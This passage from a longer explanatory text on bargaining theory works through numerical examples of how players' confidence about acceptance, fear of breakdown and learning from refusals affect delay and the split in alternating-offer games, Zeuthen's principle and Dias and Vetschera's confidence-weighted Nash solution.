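Strictly, W should also include the value of being able to refuse again. *Accepting Optimally in Automated Negotiation with Incomplete Information* describes an opponent who makes random offers, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. Suppose two more offers will come after the current one before the deadline. The last offer is worth 0.5 on average, so one should accept the next-to-last only if it is above 0.5. Waiting is therefore worth 0.625 on average, and one should refuse any current offer below that, even though the average offer is 0.5.

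### How sure player 2 has to be

Suppose player 1 offers the equilibrium 0.474 and player 2 is thinking of demanding 0.6. Valued in round 1, the demand is worth 0.54 if it succeeds and 0.384 if it fails. He stands to gain 0.066 or lose 0.090, so he should refuse the offer only if he puts the chance of success above about 0.576. For any offer and any demand above W, the break-even probability is

p = (y/δ − W) / (x − W)

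The table applies this to an offer of 0.474.

| Player 2's planned demand | Chance of acceptance needed to justify refusing 0.474 |
|---|---|
| 0.526 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.809 |
| 0.6 | 0.576 |
| 0.7 | 0.365 |
| 0.8 | 0.268 |
| 1 | 0.174 |

Player 2 will refuse a fair offer for what he thinks is only a 27 percent chance of getting 0.8, although the true chance is zero.

Patience makes such gambles more tempting. If δ is 0.99 for both players, player 1's equilibrium offer is 0.497, and player 2 loses only about 2 percent of it if his counter-offer is refused. A 9 percent chance of getting 0.6 then justifies refusing. When rounds are short, a player can persuade himself to refuse with very little confidence that his counter-offer will be accepted. He loses little from each mistake, but he can make many of them.

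The break-even formula resembles an older one. If nobody discounts and W is what a player gets when talks fail, then 1 − p is the largest risk of failure the player would take to get x. Dias and Vetschera explain how the economist Frederik Zeuthen compared these risks for the two sides to predict who would concede next.

A responder can also use the formula deliberately. The LessWrong wiki article *Ultimatum game* considers a single offer to divide $10 and a responder who accepts $4 with a probability of 83 percent. A proposer who offers $4 keeps $6 if the responder accepts, so he gets $4.98 on average, slightly less than the $5 from an even split. In the same way, if player 1 accepted each demand with the probability in the table, player 2 would gain nothing by asking for more than 0.526. But player 1 would need a way to commit to this. If player 2 demanded 0.6, player 1 would do better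 to refuse for certain, because 0.4 is less than the 0.474 she can get by waiting. Responders may also refuse without any such purpose. In *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025), the responder is absentminded and may turn down even the last offer because he doesn't realise the deadline is near.

Some refusals are mistakes whatever the player believes. Suppose δ = 0.9, and player 1 refuses a share of 0.6 and then demands 0.65 in the final round. Even if she were certain that player 2 would agree, the 0.65 would be worth only 0.585 when she refused. In the supplement to *Bargaining Under Strategic Uncertainty*, Friedenberg (2019) analyzes a three-round game in which player 1 can justify refusing a share in round 2 only if it is no larger than δ times her own next demand. This condition rules out little, since at the same δ a player who is sure of getting everything in the next round can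 justify refusing 0.9.

### Choosing the counter-offer

Player 2 can usually choose from more than one demand. Raising his demand slightly brings him more if player 1 accepts but makes it less likely that she will. He should keep raising it until the two effects balance.

Suppose he believes that the highest demand player 1 will accept is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. Within that range, p(x) = (0.8 − x)/0.4. The value of a demand in round 2 can then be written as

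W + (x − W)(0.8 − x)/0.4

The product (x − W)(0.8 − x) is largest when x is halfway between W and 0.8, so his best demand is 0.613. He thinks it has a 47 percent chance of being accepted. Making this demand is worth 0.514 to him in round 2, or 0.462 when discounted to round 1. This is less than the 0.474 he has been offered, so he accepts the offer.

If he shifts the whole range up to between 0.5 and 0.9, his best demand rises to 0.663 and its chance of being accepted rises to 59 percent. Refusing is now worth 0.510, so he turns the offer down. A shift of 0.03 would have been enough to change his answer. Confidence can therefore grow without affecting the outcome until a slight further increase turns an immediate deal into a refusal.

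The width of the range matters as well as its average. In the first four rows of the table, player 2 expects player 1's limit to be 0.6 on average.

| Range of player 1's highest acceptable demand, as player 2 believes | Best demand | Its chance of acceptance | Value now of refusing | Response to 0.474 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.495 | Refuse |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.563 | 0.684 | 0.468 | Accept |
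| 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.613 | 0.467 | 0.462 | Accept |
| 0.2 to 1 | 0.713 | 0.359 | 0.476 | Refuse |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.663 | 0.592 | 0.510 | Refuse |

With the narrowest range, he can choose a demand that he is sure she will accept. As the range widens, he has to risk a refusal or ask for less, and both make countering less attractive. With the widest range, countering becomes attractive again, because he thinks she might accept a very high demand and he loses no more than before if she refuses. A player with almost no idea what the other side will accept may therefore have good reason to demand a lot, so doubt doesn't always make a bargainer cautious.

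Nash used the same trade-off in 1953 in a game that Binmore and colleagues describe. Both players make final demands simultaneously, and they share a slight doubt about how much there is to divide. Binmore and colleagues write each player's payoff in the same form as above, with the no-deal payoff in place of W and the probability that the demands are compatible in place of p. As the doubt shrinks, the players' demands approach the Nash bargaining solution. Uncertainty helps to select a single agreement here, but only because both players have the same doubt and know it, whereas player 2's belief about player 1 may be both private and wrong.

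### When player 1 knows that player 2 is confident

The confident player 2 believes that player 1's limit is between 0.5 and 0.9. If player 1 knows this, she knows that he will refuse anything below 0.510. She can offer him 0.510 and keep 0.490, or she can offer 0.474, wait for his counter-offer to fail, and settle in round 3 for 0.526. Getting 0.526 in round 3 is worth only 0.426 to her now, so she offers 0.510 and he accepts immediately, gaining 0.036 from his unfounded confidence.

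The gain can be larger if player 2's confidence lasts. The figure of 0.510 assumes that he expects only 0.474 in round 3. If both players expect him to be just as confident in that round, W is higher, and the smallest offer he will accept now rises to 0.530. Player 1 then expects to keep less in later rounds. This makes her weaker, though not as weak as player 2 thinks, and she would now accept a counter-offer of up to 0.577.

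There is a limit to how much player 1 will offer a confident player 2. Suppose he is certain that she will accept his demand for 0.7 in round 2. Refusing her first offer is then worth 0.63 to him, and matching that would leave her 0.37. She does better to let him make his demand, refuse it and offer him 0.474 in round 3, provided that her refusal corrects his belief. This is worth 0.426 to her in round 1, so she will offer him at most 0.574 then. Being known to be confident therefore helps player 2 only as long as player 1 does better by satisfying him than by proving him wrong.

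Since known confidence can raise an offer, people have a reason to fake it. Park (2022), in *Essays on the Theory of Bargaining and Economics of Matching Platforms*, studied this incentive for a different belief, optimism about who will make the later offers. A more optimistic player settles later, but Park found that the better terms outweigh the delay. A player therefore always envies a more optimistic one whose optimism the other side believes. When the other side is unsure how optimistic a player is, a less optimistic player will imitate a more optimistic one if the other side already thinks extreme optimism is likely enough.

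A player may also be tempted to feign confidence about acceptance. Suppose player 2 is not confident at all but refuses 0.474, and player 1 concludes that he is confident. She then expects to have to offer him 0.510 in round 3, which would leave her with 0.490, worth 0.441 in round 2. She would therefore accept a demand of 0.559 in round 2. That is worth 0.503 to him in round 1, more than the 0.474 he refused. But if she expects him to pretend, she shouldn't take his refusal as proof that he is confident.

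### When player 1 does not know

Now suppose player 1 doesn't know that player 2 is confident. She offers him 0.474, expecting him to accept. He refuses and demands 0.663, which would leave her with 0.337. She refuses because she can get 0.526 in round 3, which is worth 0.474 to her in round 2. In round 3 she offers him 0.474 again, and he accepts.

Player 2 has accepted the same share that he turned down two rounds earlier, and it is now worth 0.384 in round 1 terms. He had expected refusing to be worth 0.510. The value of Player 1's share has also fallen, from 0.526 to 0.426, though she made no mistake about her own position. The two rounds of delay have destroyed 19 percent of the surplus.

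Between these extremes, player 1 may suspect, but not be sure, that player 2 is confident. She then has an acceptance belief of her own and faces the same kind of choice. If she offers 0.510, she keeps 0.490 for certain. If she offers 0.474, she keeps 0.526 when player 2 is an ordinary player and ends up with 0.426 when he is confident. She should make the lower offer if she thinks the chance that he is confident is below about 36 percent. If she correctly believes that a quarter of the people she deals with are confident, her best policy is to make the lower offer to everyone, even though a quarter of her negotiations will stall.

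Feinberg and Skrzypacz (2005), in *Uncertainty about Uncertainty and Delay in Bargaining*, studied a related situation in which only the seller makes offers. The buyer knows how much he values the object but not what the seller believes about that value. When the seller asks for a high price, the buyer can't tell whether she knows he values the object highly or merely hopes he does. They found that this second layer of uncertainty can delay agreement even when the seller can make offers in quick succession. If the buyer thinks there is some chance that the seller knows his exact value, delay is unavoidable in a class of equilibria.

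Telling the other side about one's confidence doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since anyone can claim to be confident. In Cramton's *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (1984), a seller wants the buyer to believe that she values the object highly. Saying so doesn't persuade the buyer, because every seller would say the same. She has to ask a price so high that it delays agreement. The delay makes her claim believable because a seller who values the object less has more to gain from a quick sale and won't imitate her.

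### Too little confidence

A player can also underestimate what the other side will accept. Suppose player 2 thinks that player 1's limit is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6, when it is really 0.526. His best counter-offer is 0.513, but he thinks it has only a 22 percent chance of being accepted. Refusing is worth 0.401 to him, so he will accept any offer of at least that much.

If player 1 doesn't know this, she offers the usual 0.474 and he accepts gladly, so his mistake doesn't reduce his share. If she does know, she offers 0.401 and keeps 0.599. Her knowledge therefore has the opposite effect from the one it had with the confident player.

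| Player 2's belief about player 1's limit | Does player 1 know his belief? | When they agree | Player 2's payoff | Player 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (0.526) | Yes | Round 1 | 0.474 | 0.526 |
| Too high (0.5 to 0.9) | Yes | Round 1 | 0.510 | 0.490 |
| Too high (0.5 to 0.9) | No | Round 3 | 0.384 | 0.426 |
| Too low (0.2 to 0.6) | Yes | Round 1 | 0.401 | 0.599 |
| Too low (0.2 to 0.6) | No | Round 1 | 0.474 | 0.526 |

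A lasting lack of confidence does more harm. If both players expect player 2 to remain unconfident, he also expects less from round 3, and the smallest offer he will accept falls to 0.308. Player 1 can then count on keeping 0.692 in the next round, so she would refuse any demand above 0.377. His average guess about her limit was 0.4, which was wrong at first but is now nearly correct because she knows his belief and exploits it.

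In the extreme case, player 2 believes that player 1 will never accept a counter-offer, so his right to make one is worthless to him. He then ends up with nothing, as in the game where player 1 makes every offer, if she knows what he believes and he expects her to keep refusing.

When player 2 makes a counter-offer, he usually loses less by asking for too little than by asking for too much. If player 1's opening offer is 0.35, the underconfident player 2 refuses it and asks for 0.513, which she accepts. She would have accepted a demand of up to 0.526, so he has lost 0.013. If he had instead asked for 0.013 more than her limit, she would have refused, and he would have had to settle for W. He would then have lost 0.1, nearly eight times as much.

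### Learning from a refusal

When player 1 refuses 0.663, player 2 learns that her limit is lower than that. If he thought it equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9, he should now think it equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.663. In general, after she refuses a demand of d, his belief about any smaller demand x should become

new p(x) = [p(x) − p(d)] / [1 − p(d)]

and his belief about demands of d or more should fall to 0. This assumes that her limit stays the same and that she refuses only demands above it. Cramton's seller updates in the same way, by removing from consideration all the buyers who would have accepted her last price.

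In the example, a single refusal by player 1 is enough to change player 2's decision. His best demand in round 4 would be 0.545, which he now estimates has a 73 percent chance of being accepted. Waiting to make that demand is worth 0.461 to him in round 3, less than the 0.474 he is offered, so he accepts the offer he refused in round 1. He still thinks player 1 is probably more generous than she is, but he is no longer confident enough to wait.

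If player 2 doesn't update his beliefs, he refuses again for the same reasons. Each failed counter-offer takes two rounds, so the 0.474 he could have had at the start is worth 0.384 after one failed counter-offer, 0.311 after two and 0.252 after three. If neither player ever changes his mind, they never agree. Even if player 1 concedes in round 3 and offers 0.510, that is worth only 0.413 to player 2 in round 1 terms, less than the 0.474 he could have taken at the start.

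A player can also learn too little from a refusal because he can explain it as a tactic. Suppose player 2 is 95 percent sure that player 1 can accept 0.6, but thinks that even then she will refuse a quarter of the time as a bluff. He puts the chance that she will say yes at 71 percent, so he refuses 0.474 and demands 0.6. After her refusal, he is still 83 percent sure that she can accept it and gives a second attempt a 62 percent chance. This is above the break-even 57.6 percent, so he refuses again. After a second failure, the chance falls to 41 percent, and he settles in round 5 for a share worth 0.311. He applies the laws of probability correctly throughout, but does badly because of his high initial confidence and his belief that a refusal may be a bluff.

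Rubinstein's equilibrium has no learning of this kind. Binmore and colleagues point out that this looks strange when players use the same strategies regardless of what has happened. If the equilibrium requires player 1 to offer an even split but she has demanded 60 percent in every round so far, player 2 must still expect an even split next time. This does no harm in the model because the players never depart from the equilibrium. In a real negotiation, player 1's last ten demands are probably a better guide to her next one than the equilibrium is.

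Player 2 also has to consider why player 1 refuses. Cramton works out a case in which the seller makes every offer, the object is worth nothing to her, and its value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With both discount factors at 0.9, his formulas give an opening price of 0.240, followed by 0.183, 0.139 and 0.105 if the buyer keeps refusing. The buyer accepts the opening price only 24 percent of the time, whereas a seller who assumed he would accept any price below his value would expect 76 percent. A buyer who values the object at 0.7 refuses 0.240 because he expects to pay 0.183 in the next round. What the other side will accept therefore depends on what they expect to be offered later, as well as on what the deal is worth to them. Players may also refuse offers when there is no doubt about values. In Friedenberg's main paper, the players know each other's payoffs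 and can still reach agreement late, because after a surprise move they are unsure what the other will do.

Yildiz (2004), in *Waiting to Persuade*, found that patient players who are optimistic about their bargaining power may delay agreement when they expect the other side to learn from events and change its mind.

Within a single negotiation, confident players correct their estimates more reliably than timid ones, because a player who asks for too much is refused and can lower his estimate. If he asks for too little, the other side accepts, and the bargaining ends before he can find out that it would have given him more.

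## Fear of breakdown and expectations about the final settlement

In the examples so far, a failed counter-offer delays player 2's payoff by a round or more. Negotiators often have more to fear from the talks ending without agreement. Two firms that want to buy a plot of land together may argue about their shares until someone else buys it. A government may lose patience with a labour dispute and impose terms that neither side likes. Muthoo (2009), in *Risk of Breakdown*, mentions that people also get fed up with long negotiations and walk out at unpredictable moments. Walking out is odd for a rational player, who could still get more than nothing by accepting the last offer. The basic models therefore treat breakdown as an event outside the players' control.

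In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (1986), Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky compared two versions of the alternating-offer game. In one, the players want to settle because they are impatient, and in the other because the talks may break down. Each version has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the split approaches a Nash bargaining solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible.

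### When any refusal may be the last

Suppose neither player minds waiting, but after each refusal the talks end with probability p and both players get 0. If player 2 refuses an offer, he gets to make his own only with probability 1 − p. If he would then keep y, refusing is worth (1 − p)y to him. An impatient player with δ = 1 − p would value it at the same amount, so the indifference conditions and the split are the same as with discounting. When both players put p at 0.1, player 1 keeps 0.526 and offers 0.474, as she does when both discount factors are 0.9.

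A player who refuses too often experiences impatience and the risk of breakdown differently. An impatient player loses a tenth of the value with each refusal, whereas a player who faces a 10 percent risk of breakdown each time usually loses nothing and occasionally loses everything. The talks have a 59 percent chance of surviving five refusals in a row, after which he may well decide that the danger was never serious. If the talks do collapse, he learns that he was refusing too often when it is too late to change his behavior in that negotiation.

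Attitudes to risk now affect the split directly, as they do in Nash's solution. Suppose player 1 dislikes gambles, so that her utility is the square root of her share, while player 2's utility is proportional to his share. If the probability p of breakdown after each rejection is 0.1, player 1 gets only 0.369 of the total even though she proposes first. If p is 0.01, she gets 0.337, close to the third that Nash's formula gives her.

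The division also depends on what each player would receive after a breakdown. If player 1 would get 0.2 and player 2 nothing, she keeps 0.621 when p is 0.1, and her share approaches 0.6 as p shrinks. The 0.2 affects her share because the talks may end by chance. If it were an outside option, it would have no effect, because she would never choose to leave for it.

Binmore and colleagues combine the risk of breakdown with impatience in their 1989 survey. Let λ be the rate at which talks break down and ρ a player's discount rate. As rounds become very short, the split approaches the asymmetric Nash solution in which each player's weight is proportional to 1/(λ + ρ). If a player would get b after a breakdown, that player's fallback in the formula is λb/(λ + ρ).

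Suppose the players have discount rates of 5 and 10 percent a year and get nothing after a breakdown. With no risk of breakdown, the more patient player gets two thirds of the surplus. If talks break down at a rate of 50 percent a year, she gets only 52.2 percent. The breakdown rate is the same for both players and much higher than either discount rate, so her patience hardly helps her.

### When one player is more afraid than the other

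Nothing in the calculation requires the players to agree about the risk. Let p₁ and p₂ be their breakdown beliefs, and suppose that each knows the other's. Replacing the discount factors in the patience formula with 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₂ gives player 1's share when she proposes first:

x = p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)

| Player 1's breakdown belief | Player 2's breakdown belief | Player 1's share |
|---|---|---|
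| 1% | 1% | 0.503 |
| 1% | 3% | 0.756 |
| 3% | 1% | 0.252 |
| 3% | 3% | 0.508 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.751 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.811 |

In the second row, player 1 offers player 2 a share of 0.244. If player 2 refuses and the talks continue, he can keep 0.252, because player 1 would reject anything below 0.748. Player 2 thinks the talks have a 97 percent chance of continuing, so refusing is worth 0.244 to him, the same as the offer, and he accepts.

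When both probabilities are small, player 1's share is close to p₂/(p₁ + p₂), so it depends almost entirely on the ratio of p₂ to p₁. Beliefs of 1 and 3 in a thousand give nearly the same split as beliefs of 1 and 3 in a hundred. Dias and Vetschera cite the 1986 paper and Muthoo's textbook for the point that unequal beliefs about the bargaining environment can lead to the asymmetric Nash solution, just as unequal discount rates can.

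The players settle in round 1, so neither finds out who was right about the risk of breakdown. If the true risk is 1 percent, player 2 loses about half of the 0.497 he would have received without his extra fear.

To get 0.756, player 1 must be calm and player 2 must know that she is. If he thinks she is as worried as he is, he expects a nearly even split and refuses anything below 0.492. If she thinks he is as calm as she is, she offers him 0.497 and he accepts. They then divide the surplus almost evenly, even though their beliefs differ by as much as before.

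The less fearful player also gains most from a difference of two percentage points in fear of breakdown when both players lose almost nothing from waiting itself. If both players have ordinary discount factors of 0.9 as well as breakdown beliefs of 1 and 3 percent, player 1's share falls from 0.756 to 0.572.

In all these cases p stays the same however the players behave. In a 2020 model, Rasmusen instead makes breakdown more likely when the players are tougher. The player with the larger share would lose more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough. This pushes the players towards an even split. If a breakdown causes only a delay, they still divide the surplus exactly in half, but some delay occurs in equilibrium.

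### Zeuthen's principle

Rubinstein's players agree immediately, whether they fear delay or breakdown. In 1930, Zeuthen used the fear of breakdown to explain something closer to haggling, in which two parties have made incompatible offers and one has to concede. Economists often call the resulting theory the Zeuthen–Hicks model, after him and the British economist John Hicks.

Suppose an object is worth 0 to the seller and 1 to the buyer, so the price is the seller's share. The seller asks for 0.8 and the buyer offers 0.3. She can take 0.3 for certain, or insist on 0.8 and risk getting nothing. Insisting is worthwhile as long as the risk is below (0.8 − 0.3)/0.8, or 62.5 percent. The buyer would keep 0.7 at his own price and 0.2 at hers, so he can tolerate a risk of up to (0.7 − 0.2)/0.7, or 71.4 percent. Under Zeuthen's principle, the side with the lower limit concedes next, so here the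 seller does.

To see where this leads, call the seller player 1 and the buyer player 2, with utilities u₁ and u₂. Let s be the price she asks and b the price he offers, and let both get 0 if the talks fail. Her limit is lower than his when

[u₁(s) − u₁(b)] / u₁(s) < [u₂(b) − u₂(s)] / u₂(b)

Subtracting both sides from 1 and multiplying out the denominators turns this into

u₁(s) × u₂(s) < u₁(b) × u₂(b)

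These are the Nash products of the two offers, so the side whose own offer has the lower product always has to concede. The seller's price of 0.8 gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the buyer's 0.3 gives 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the seller has to concede.

To shift the pressure to the buyer, the seller needs a price with a product above 0.21, so she must go below 0.7. At 0.69 the product is 0.214, and the buyer now has the lower limit. He can shift the pressure back by offering 0.32, which has a product of 0.218. Each concession has a higher product than the other side's last offer, so the products rise until they reach their maximum. For these two parties the maximum is 0.25, at a price of 0.5, which is the Nash solution.

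Risk aversion weakens a bargainer here as well. Suppose the seller's utility is the square root of the price, and she asks for 0.6 while the buyer offers 0.4, equally far from the middle. The buyer would still accept a breakdown risk of up to 33 percent rather than concede, but the seller would accept only 18 percent. She therefore has to concede, and the process continues until the price falls to about a third.

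### Why rational players might follow the principle

Zeuthen's comparison is easy to calculate, but it is less obvious why a rational seller should concede because her limit is lower. John Harsanyi, who in 1956 set out how Zeuthen's theory relates to Nash's, later tried to explain this. In his simplest version, as Binmore and colleagues describe it, both parties state their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, both decide simultaneously whether to concede or hold out. A party that concedes gets what the other offered, and if both hold out they get nothing.

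When the proposed prices are 0.8 and 0.3, this second stage has three Nash equilibria. In one, the seller concedes and the buyer holds out, and in another they do the reverse. In the third, both choose at random. The buyer holds out with a probability of 62.5 percent, which makes the seller indifferent between conceding and holding out, and the seller holds out with a probability of 71.4 percent. In this third equilibrium, they end up with nothing 45 percent of the time, and on average neither does better than by conceding.

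Zeuthen's principle selects the equilibrium in which the seller concedes, because that equilibrium has the larger Nash product. If both parties know in advance that the principle will settle any conflict this way, they open with compatible demands at the Nash solution. Dias and Vetschera report Harsanyi's argument that no other rule is consistent with the probabilities rational players could assign to each other's behaviour. But Binmore and colleagues call the assumptions behind Harsanyi's choice of equilibrium "semi-cooperative". Without those assumptions, the buyer could concede instead without either player making a mistake. The principle thus has less support than Rubinstein's split, which follows from the requirement that threats be credible.

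Binmore and colleagues also describe a variation by Vincent Crawford in which backing down carries a penalty, and the parties don't know its size when they state their demands. Talks can then end in an impasse. A larger penalty doesn't necessarily make an impasse less likely, even though the parties know about the penalty before they commit themselves.

### Expecting less than the full demand

In Zeuthen's calculation, a seller who insists on 0.8 expects to get either 0.8 or nothing. Few sellers would be that hopeful. Dias and Vetschera instead let her settlement expectation, the price z₁ she foresees if the talks survive, depend on her confidence, γ₁, a number above 0 and no higher than 1:

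u₁(z₁) = γ₁u₁(s) + (1 − γ₁)u₁(b)

When the seller's confidence, γ₁, equals 1, she expects to get her full demand, as in Zeuthen's version. As γ₁ approaches 0, she expects hardly more than the buyer is already offering. The buyer's confidence, γ₂, works the same way. Confidence here is a belief about dealing with this particular person and excludes any hope of finding a better partner.

At each turn the seller can accept b, repeat her old price or reduce it. Let p be the probability that the talks break down before an agreement. She prefers to continue if

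(1 − p)u₁(z₁) > u₁(b)

The highest risk she will take is therefore [u₁(z₁) − u₁(b)] / u₁(z₁). Suppose the offers are again 0.8 and 0.3, with γ₁ = 0.8 and γ₂ = 0.4. The seller expects a price of 0.7, which is 80 percent of the way from the buyer's offer to hers, so the highest risk she will take is 57 percent. The buyer expects a price of 0.6, which would leave him 0.4, so the highest risk he will take is 50 percent. Because his figure is lower, the buyer now has to concede, whereas in Zeuthen's original calculation the seller did.

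Dias and Vetschera explain more simply than Harsanyi why the side with the lower limit moves. When both parties repeat their offers, the stalemate makes a breakdown more likely. The risk starts low, so both insist at first. It rises until it reaches one party's limit, and that party then concedes enough to leave the other with the lower limit. Each party can tell when the risk has reached its own limit without knowing anything about the other's preferences. However, Vetschera and Dias (2023) point out in *Confidence in bargaining processes and outcomes* that a party would need to know the other's utilities and expectations to work out the smallest sufficient concession.

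The explanation assumes that both sides perceive the rising risk roughly similarly. In the example, the buyer gives way when the risk reaches 50 percent. If the seller overestimates the risk by a quarter, she believes it has reached her limit of 57 percent when it is really 46 percent, so she gives way first. A high settlement expectation does not help a party who is also too afraid of a breakdown. Dias and Vetschera note that two parties who both overestimate the danger will agree sooner than necessary. Two who underestimate it will prolong the stalemate and are more likely to end up with nothing.

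### Why the ratio of confidences determines the price

The seller's limit is lower than the buyer's when u₁(z₁)u₂(s) < u₁(b)u₂(z₂). After inserting the two settlement expectations, the term u₁(b)u₂(s) appears on both sides. Removing it leaves the condition for a concession by the seller:

γ₁[u₁(s) − u₁(b)]u₂(s) < γ₂[u₂(b) − u₂(s)]u₁(b)

If both confidences double, both sides of the inequality double, so the same party still has to concede. A seller and buyer with confidences of 0.8 and 0.4 therefore end up at the same price as a pair with 0.2 and 0.1. Two equally confident parties reach the ordinary Nash solution even if both are timid.

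With utilities proportional to money, both brackets equal s − b, and the condition becomes

γ₁(1 − s) < γ₂b

Here 1 − s is what the seller's offer would leave the buyer, and b is what the buyer's offer would give the seller. If she is twice as confident as he is, she has to concede only when he offers her more than twice as much as she offers him.

Suppose they bargain in hundredths, starting with her demand for 1 and his offer of 0.10. She comes down to 0.94 and he goes up to 0.13. She moves to 0.93 and he moves to 0.15. From then on he gives up two hundredths for each hundredth from her, and they meet at 0.67. With infinitely small steps, the process ends where γ₁(1 − x) = γ₂x, so the final price is

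x = γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂)

Confidence in the ratio of 2 to 1 thus gives the seller two thirds of the surplus.

For curved utilities, Dias and Vetschera prove that the parties converge to the price that maximises u₁(x)^γ₁ × u₂(x)^γ₂, provided that both utility functions are concave. A party's utility is concave if each extra unit of money is worth no more to them than the one before, which is true of anyone who is neutral or averse to risk. This price is the asymmetric Nash solution with the confidences γ₁ and γ₂ as weights. If the seller's utility is the square root of the price and the buyer's is proportional to money, equal confidence gives the seller a third of the surplus. She gets half if she is twice as confident as the buyer, and two thirds if she is four times as confident.

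The asymmetric solution now has at least three possible explanations. A price of two thirds could mean that the seller is twice as confident, that the buyer is twice as impatient, or that the buyer thinks a breakdown is twice as likely. Dias and Vetschera suggest using their model to infer confidence from negotiation outcomes, but a γ inferred in this way explains no more than the old "bargaining ability" did. They also suggest measuring the parties' confidence separately and checking whether it predicts the price, which would be more informative.

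### Simulated negotiations

The proof doesn't cover parties whose utility functions are not concave. A seller who needs 0.6 to pay off a debt may care little about the difference between 0.3 and 0.4 but a great deal about the difference between 0.55 and 0.6. The weighted Nash product can then have several peaks, and the concessions may stop at one that isn't the highest.

Dias and Vetschera used simulations to find out how often this happens. They generated two sets of 100,000 bargaining problems, each with a random pair of utility functions over 513 equally spaced prices. For each problem, they tried all 400 combinations of the two parties' confidence levels, from 0.05 to 1 in steps of 0.05. The parties started at or next to opposite extremes, and whoever had to concede made the smallest concession that meant the other party had to concede next. Neither party could take back a concession.

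| Seller's confidence | Buyer's confidence | Cases that missed the highest peak | Seller's average utility, compared with the Nash solution | Joint utility, compared with the highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 9.7% | 114.5% | 98.9% |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 9.5% | 84.1% | 98.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 37.0% | 132.5% | 90.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 37.7% | 48.9% | 90.0% |

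When the parties were equally confident, they always reached the Nash solution. The more their confidence differed, the more often they missed the highest peak of the weighted product, though they usually stopped at a lower peak. For the pairs that Dias and Vetschera report, the parties missed every peak in at most about 1.6 percent of cases.

In one such failure, the best price was about 0.12 but the parties settled at 0.44. The shape of the utility functions had forced the buyer to keep raising his offer while the seller made only small concessions. By the time the pressure to concede shifted to the seller, no price above the buyer's offer would have shifted it back, so she accepted 0.44. In another problem, the seller had to cut her price from about 0.76 to 0.37 in a single step. She could find that price because the simulation gave both parties full information about each other's utilities.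 Real bargainers who understood only the prices close to their current offers might have stayed stuck.

In no simulation was the more confident party worse off than in the Nash solution, or the less confident party better off. The largest effects almost match the formula for utilities proportional to money. With confidences of 0.95 for the seller and 0.05 for the buyer, that formula gives the seller 0.95, or 190 percent of an even split, and her best result in the simulations was 189.8 percent of her Nash utility. With the confidences reversed, the formula gives her 10 percent of an even split, and her worst result was 10.1 percent of her Nash utility. The average effects were much smaller, so the formula poorly predicts how much confidence changes the outcome for a typical party with an irregular utility function.

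Dias and Vetschera calculate joint utility by adding the two parties' utilities, each on a scale from 0 to 1, although they point out that the scales aren't comparable. If utilities were proportional to money, every price would give the same total. The 10 percent loss in joint utility with very unequal confidence therefore means that the price often moves to where the less confident party loses more, on these scales, than the other gains. It doesn't mean that any of the surplus is wasted.

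### The risk of holding out

The parties in the simulation concede because they fear a random breakdown, but the simulation never draws one, so every negotiation ends in a deal. This hides an important difference between confident and timid pairs.

The table shows the highest risk that each party would accept before conceding, when utilities are proportional to money and both parties are equally confident.

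| Price asked and price offered | Both have γ = 1 | Both have γ = 0.5 | Both have γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 89% | 80% | 44% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 75% | 60% | 23% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 33% | 20% | 5% |

All three pairs would eventually agree on 0.5, but the fully confident pair would run a much higher risk of breakdown before settling. The price depends on the ratio of the two parties' confidences, and the risk they take to reach it depends on how high those confidences are. If the parties estimate that risk roughly correctly, many confident pairs should end up with no deal.

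A small risk of breakdown at each step adds up over many steps. The seller and buyer described earlier made 55 concessions before settling at 0.67. If the talks had a 1 percent chance of collapsing before each concession, 42 percent of such negotiations would end without a deal. A fair comparison of confident and timid bargainers would have to include these failures.

### Foresight, bluffing and learning

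The parties could avoid the risk of breakdown by agreeing immediately on the price where their concessions will end, as Rubinstein's players do, but Dias and Vetschera's bargainers are too shortsighted to work out that price. Their shortsightedness makes the model more plausible as a description of haggling, but it also means the parties never take advantage of how predictable they are.

The buyer and seller don't bluff either, although each has an incentive to. If both have a confidence of 0.5, they agree on a price of 0.5. If only the seller holds out as though her confidence were 1, she gets two thirds. If both bluff this way, the price returns to 0.5 and a breakdown becomes more likely.

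The model also keeps each party's confidence constant throughout the talks. Whether this is reasonable depends on the sum of the two confidences. Suppose that utilities are proportional to money, γ₁ is two thirds and γ₂ is one third. When she asks for 0.8 and he offers 0.4, both expect a final price of 0.667. They still expect this price after further small concessions, and they eventually reach it. Whenever the confidences add up to 1, the parties' expectations agree and come true, so they have no reason to change their confidence.

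If the seller and buyer both have a confidence of 0.8, they can't both be right. When their offers are 0.8 and 0.2, the seller expects a price of 0.68 and the buyer expects 0.32. When the offers have moved to 0.6 and 0.4, they expect 0.56 and 0.44. Each has conceded much more than expected, yet each still thinks the deal will be 80 percent of the way from the other's offer to their own. A sensible bargainer would have begun to doubt this well before the end.

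Dias and Vetschera find it plausible that, if confidence did change, the more confident party would become even more confident as the other gives way. In that case, their results understate how unequal the deal will be. But the confident party has to make concessions too, and if these make her less confident, the deal will be more equal than their formula predicts.

The timing of a change in confidence matters because neither party can take back an offer. Suppose the seller starts out twice as confident as the buyer and then loses half her confidence. If this happens when she is asking for 0.8 and he is offering 0.4, they end up at about 0.5. If it happens when she is asking for 0.7 and he is offering 0.6, she accepts the 0.6.

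## Optimism about future bargaining power

A union and an employer may put off a settlement until after an election because each expects the winner to take its side. Each may know exactly what the other would accept today and still disagree about who will be stronger later.

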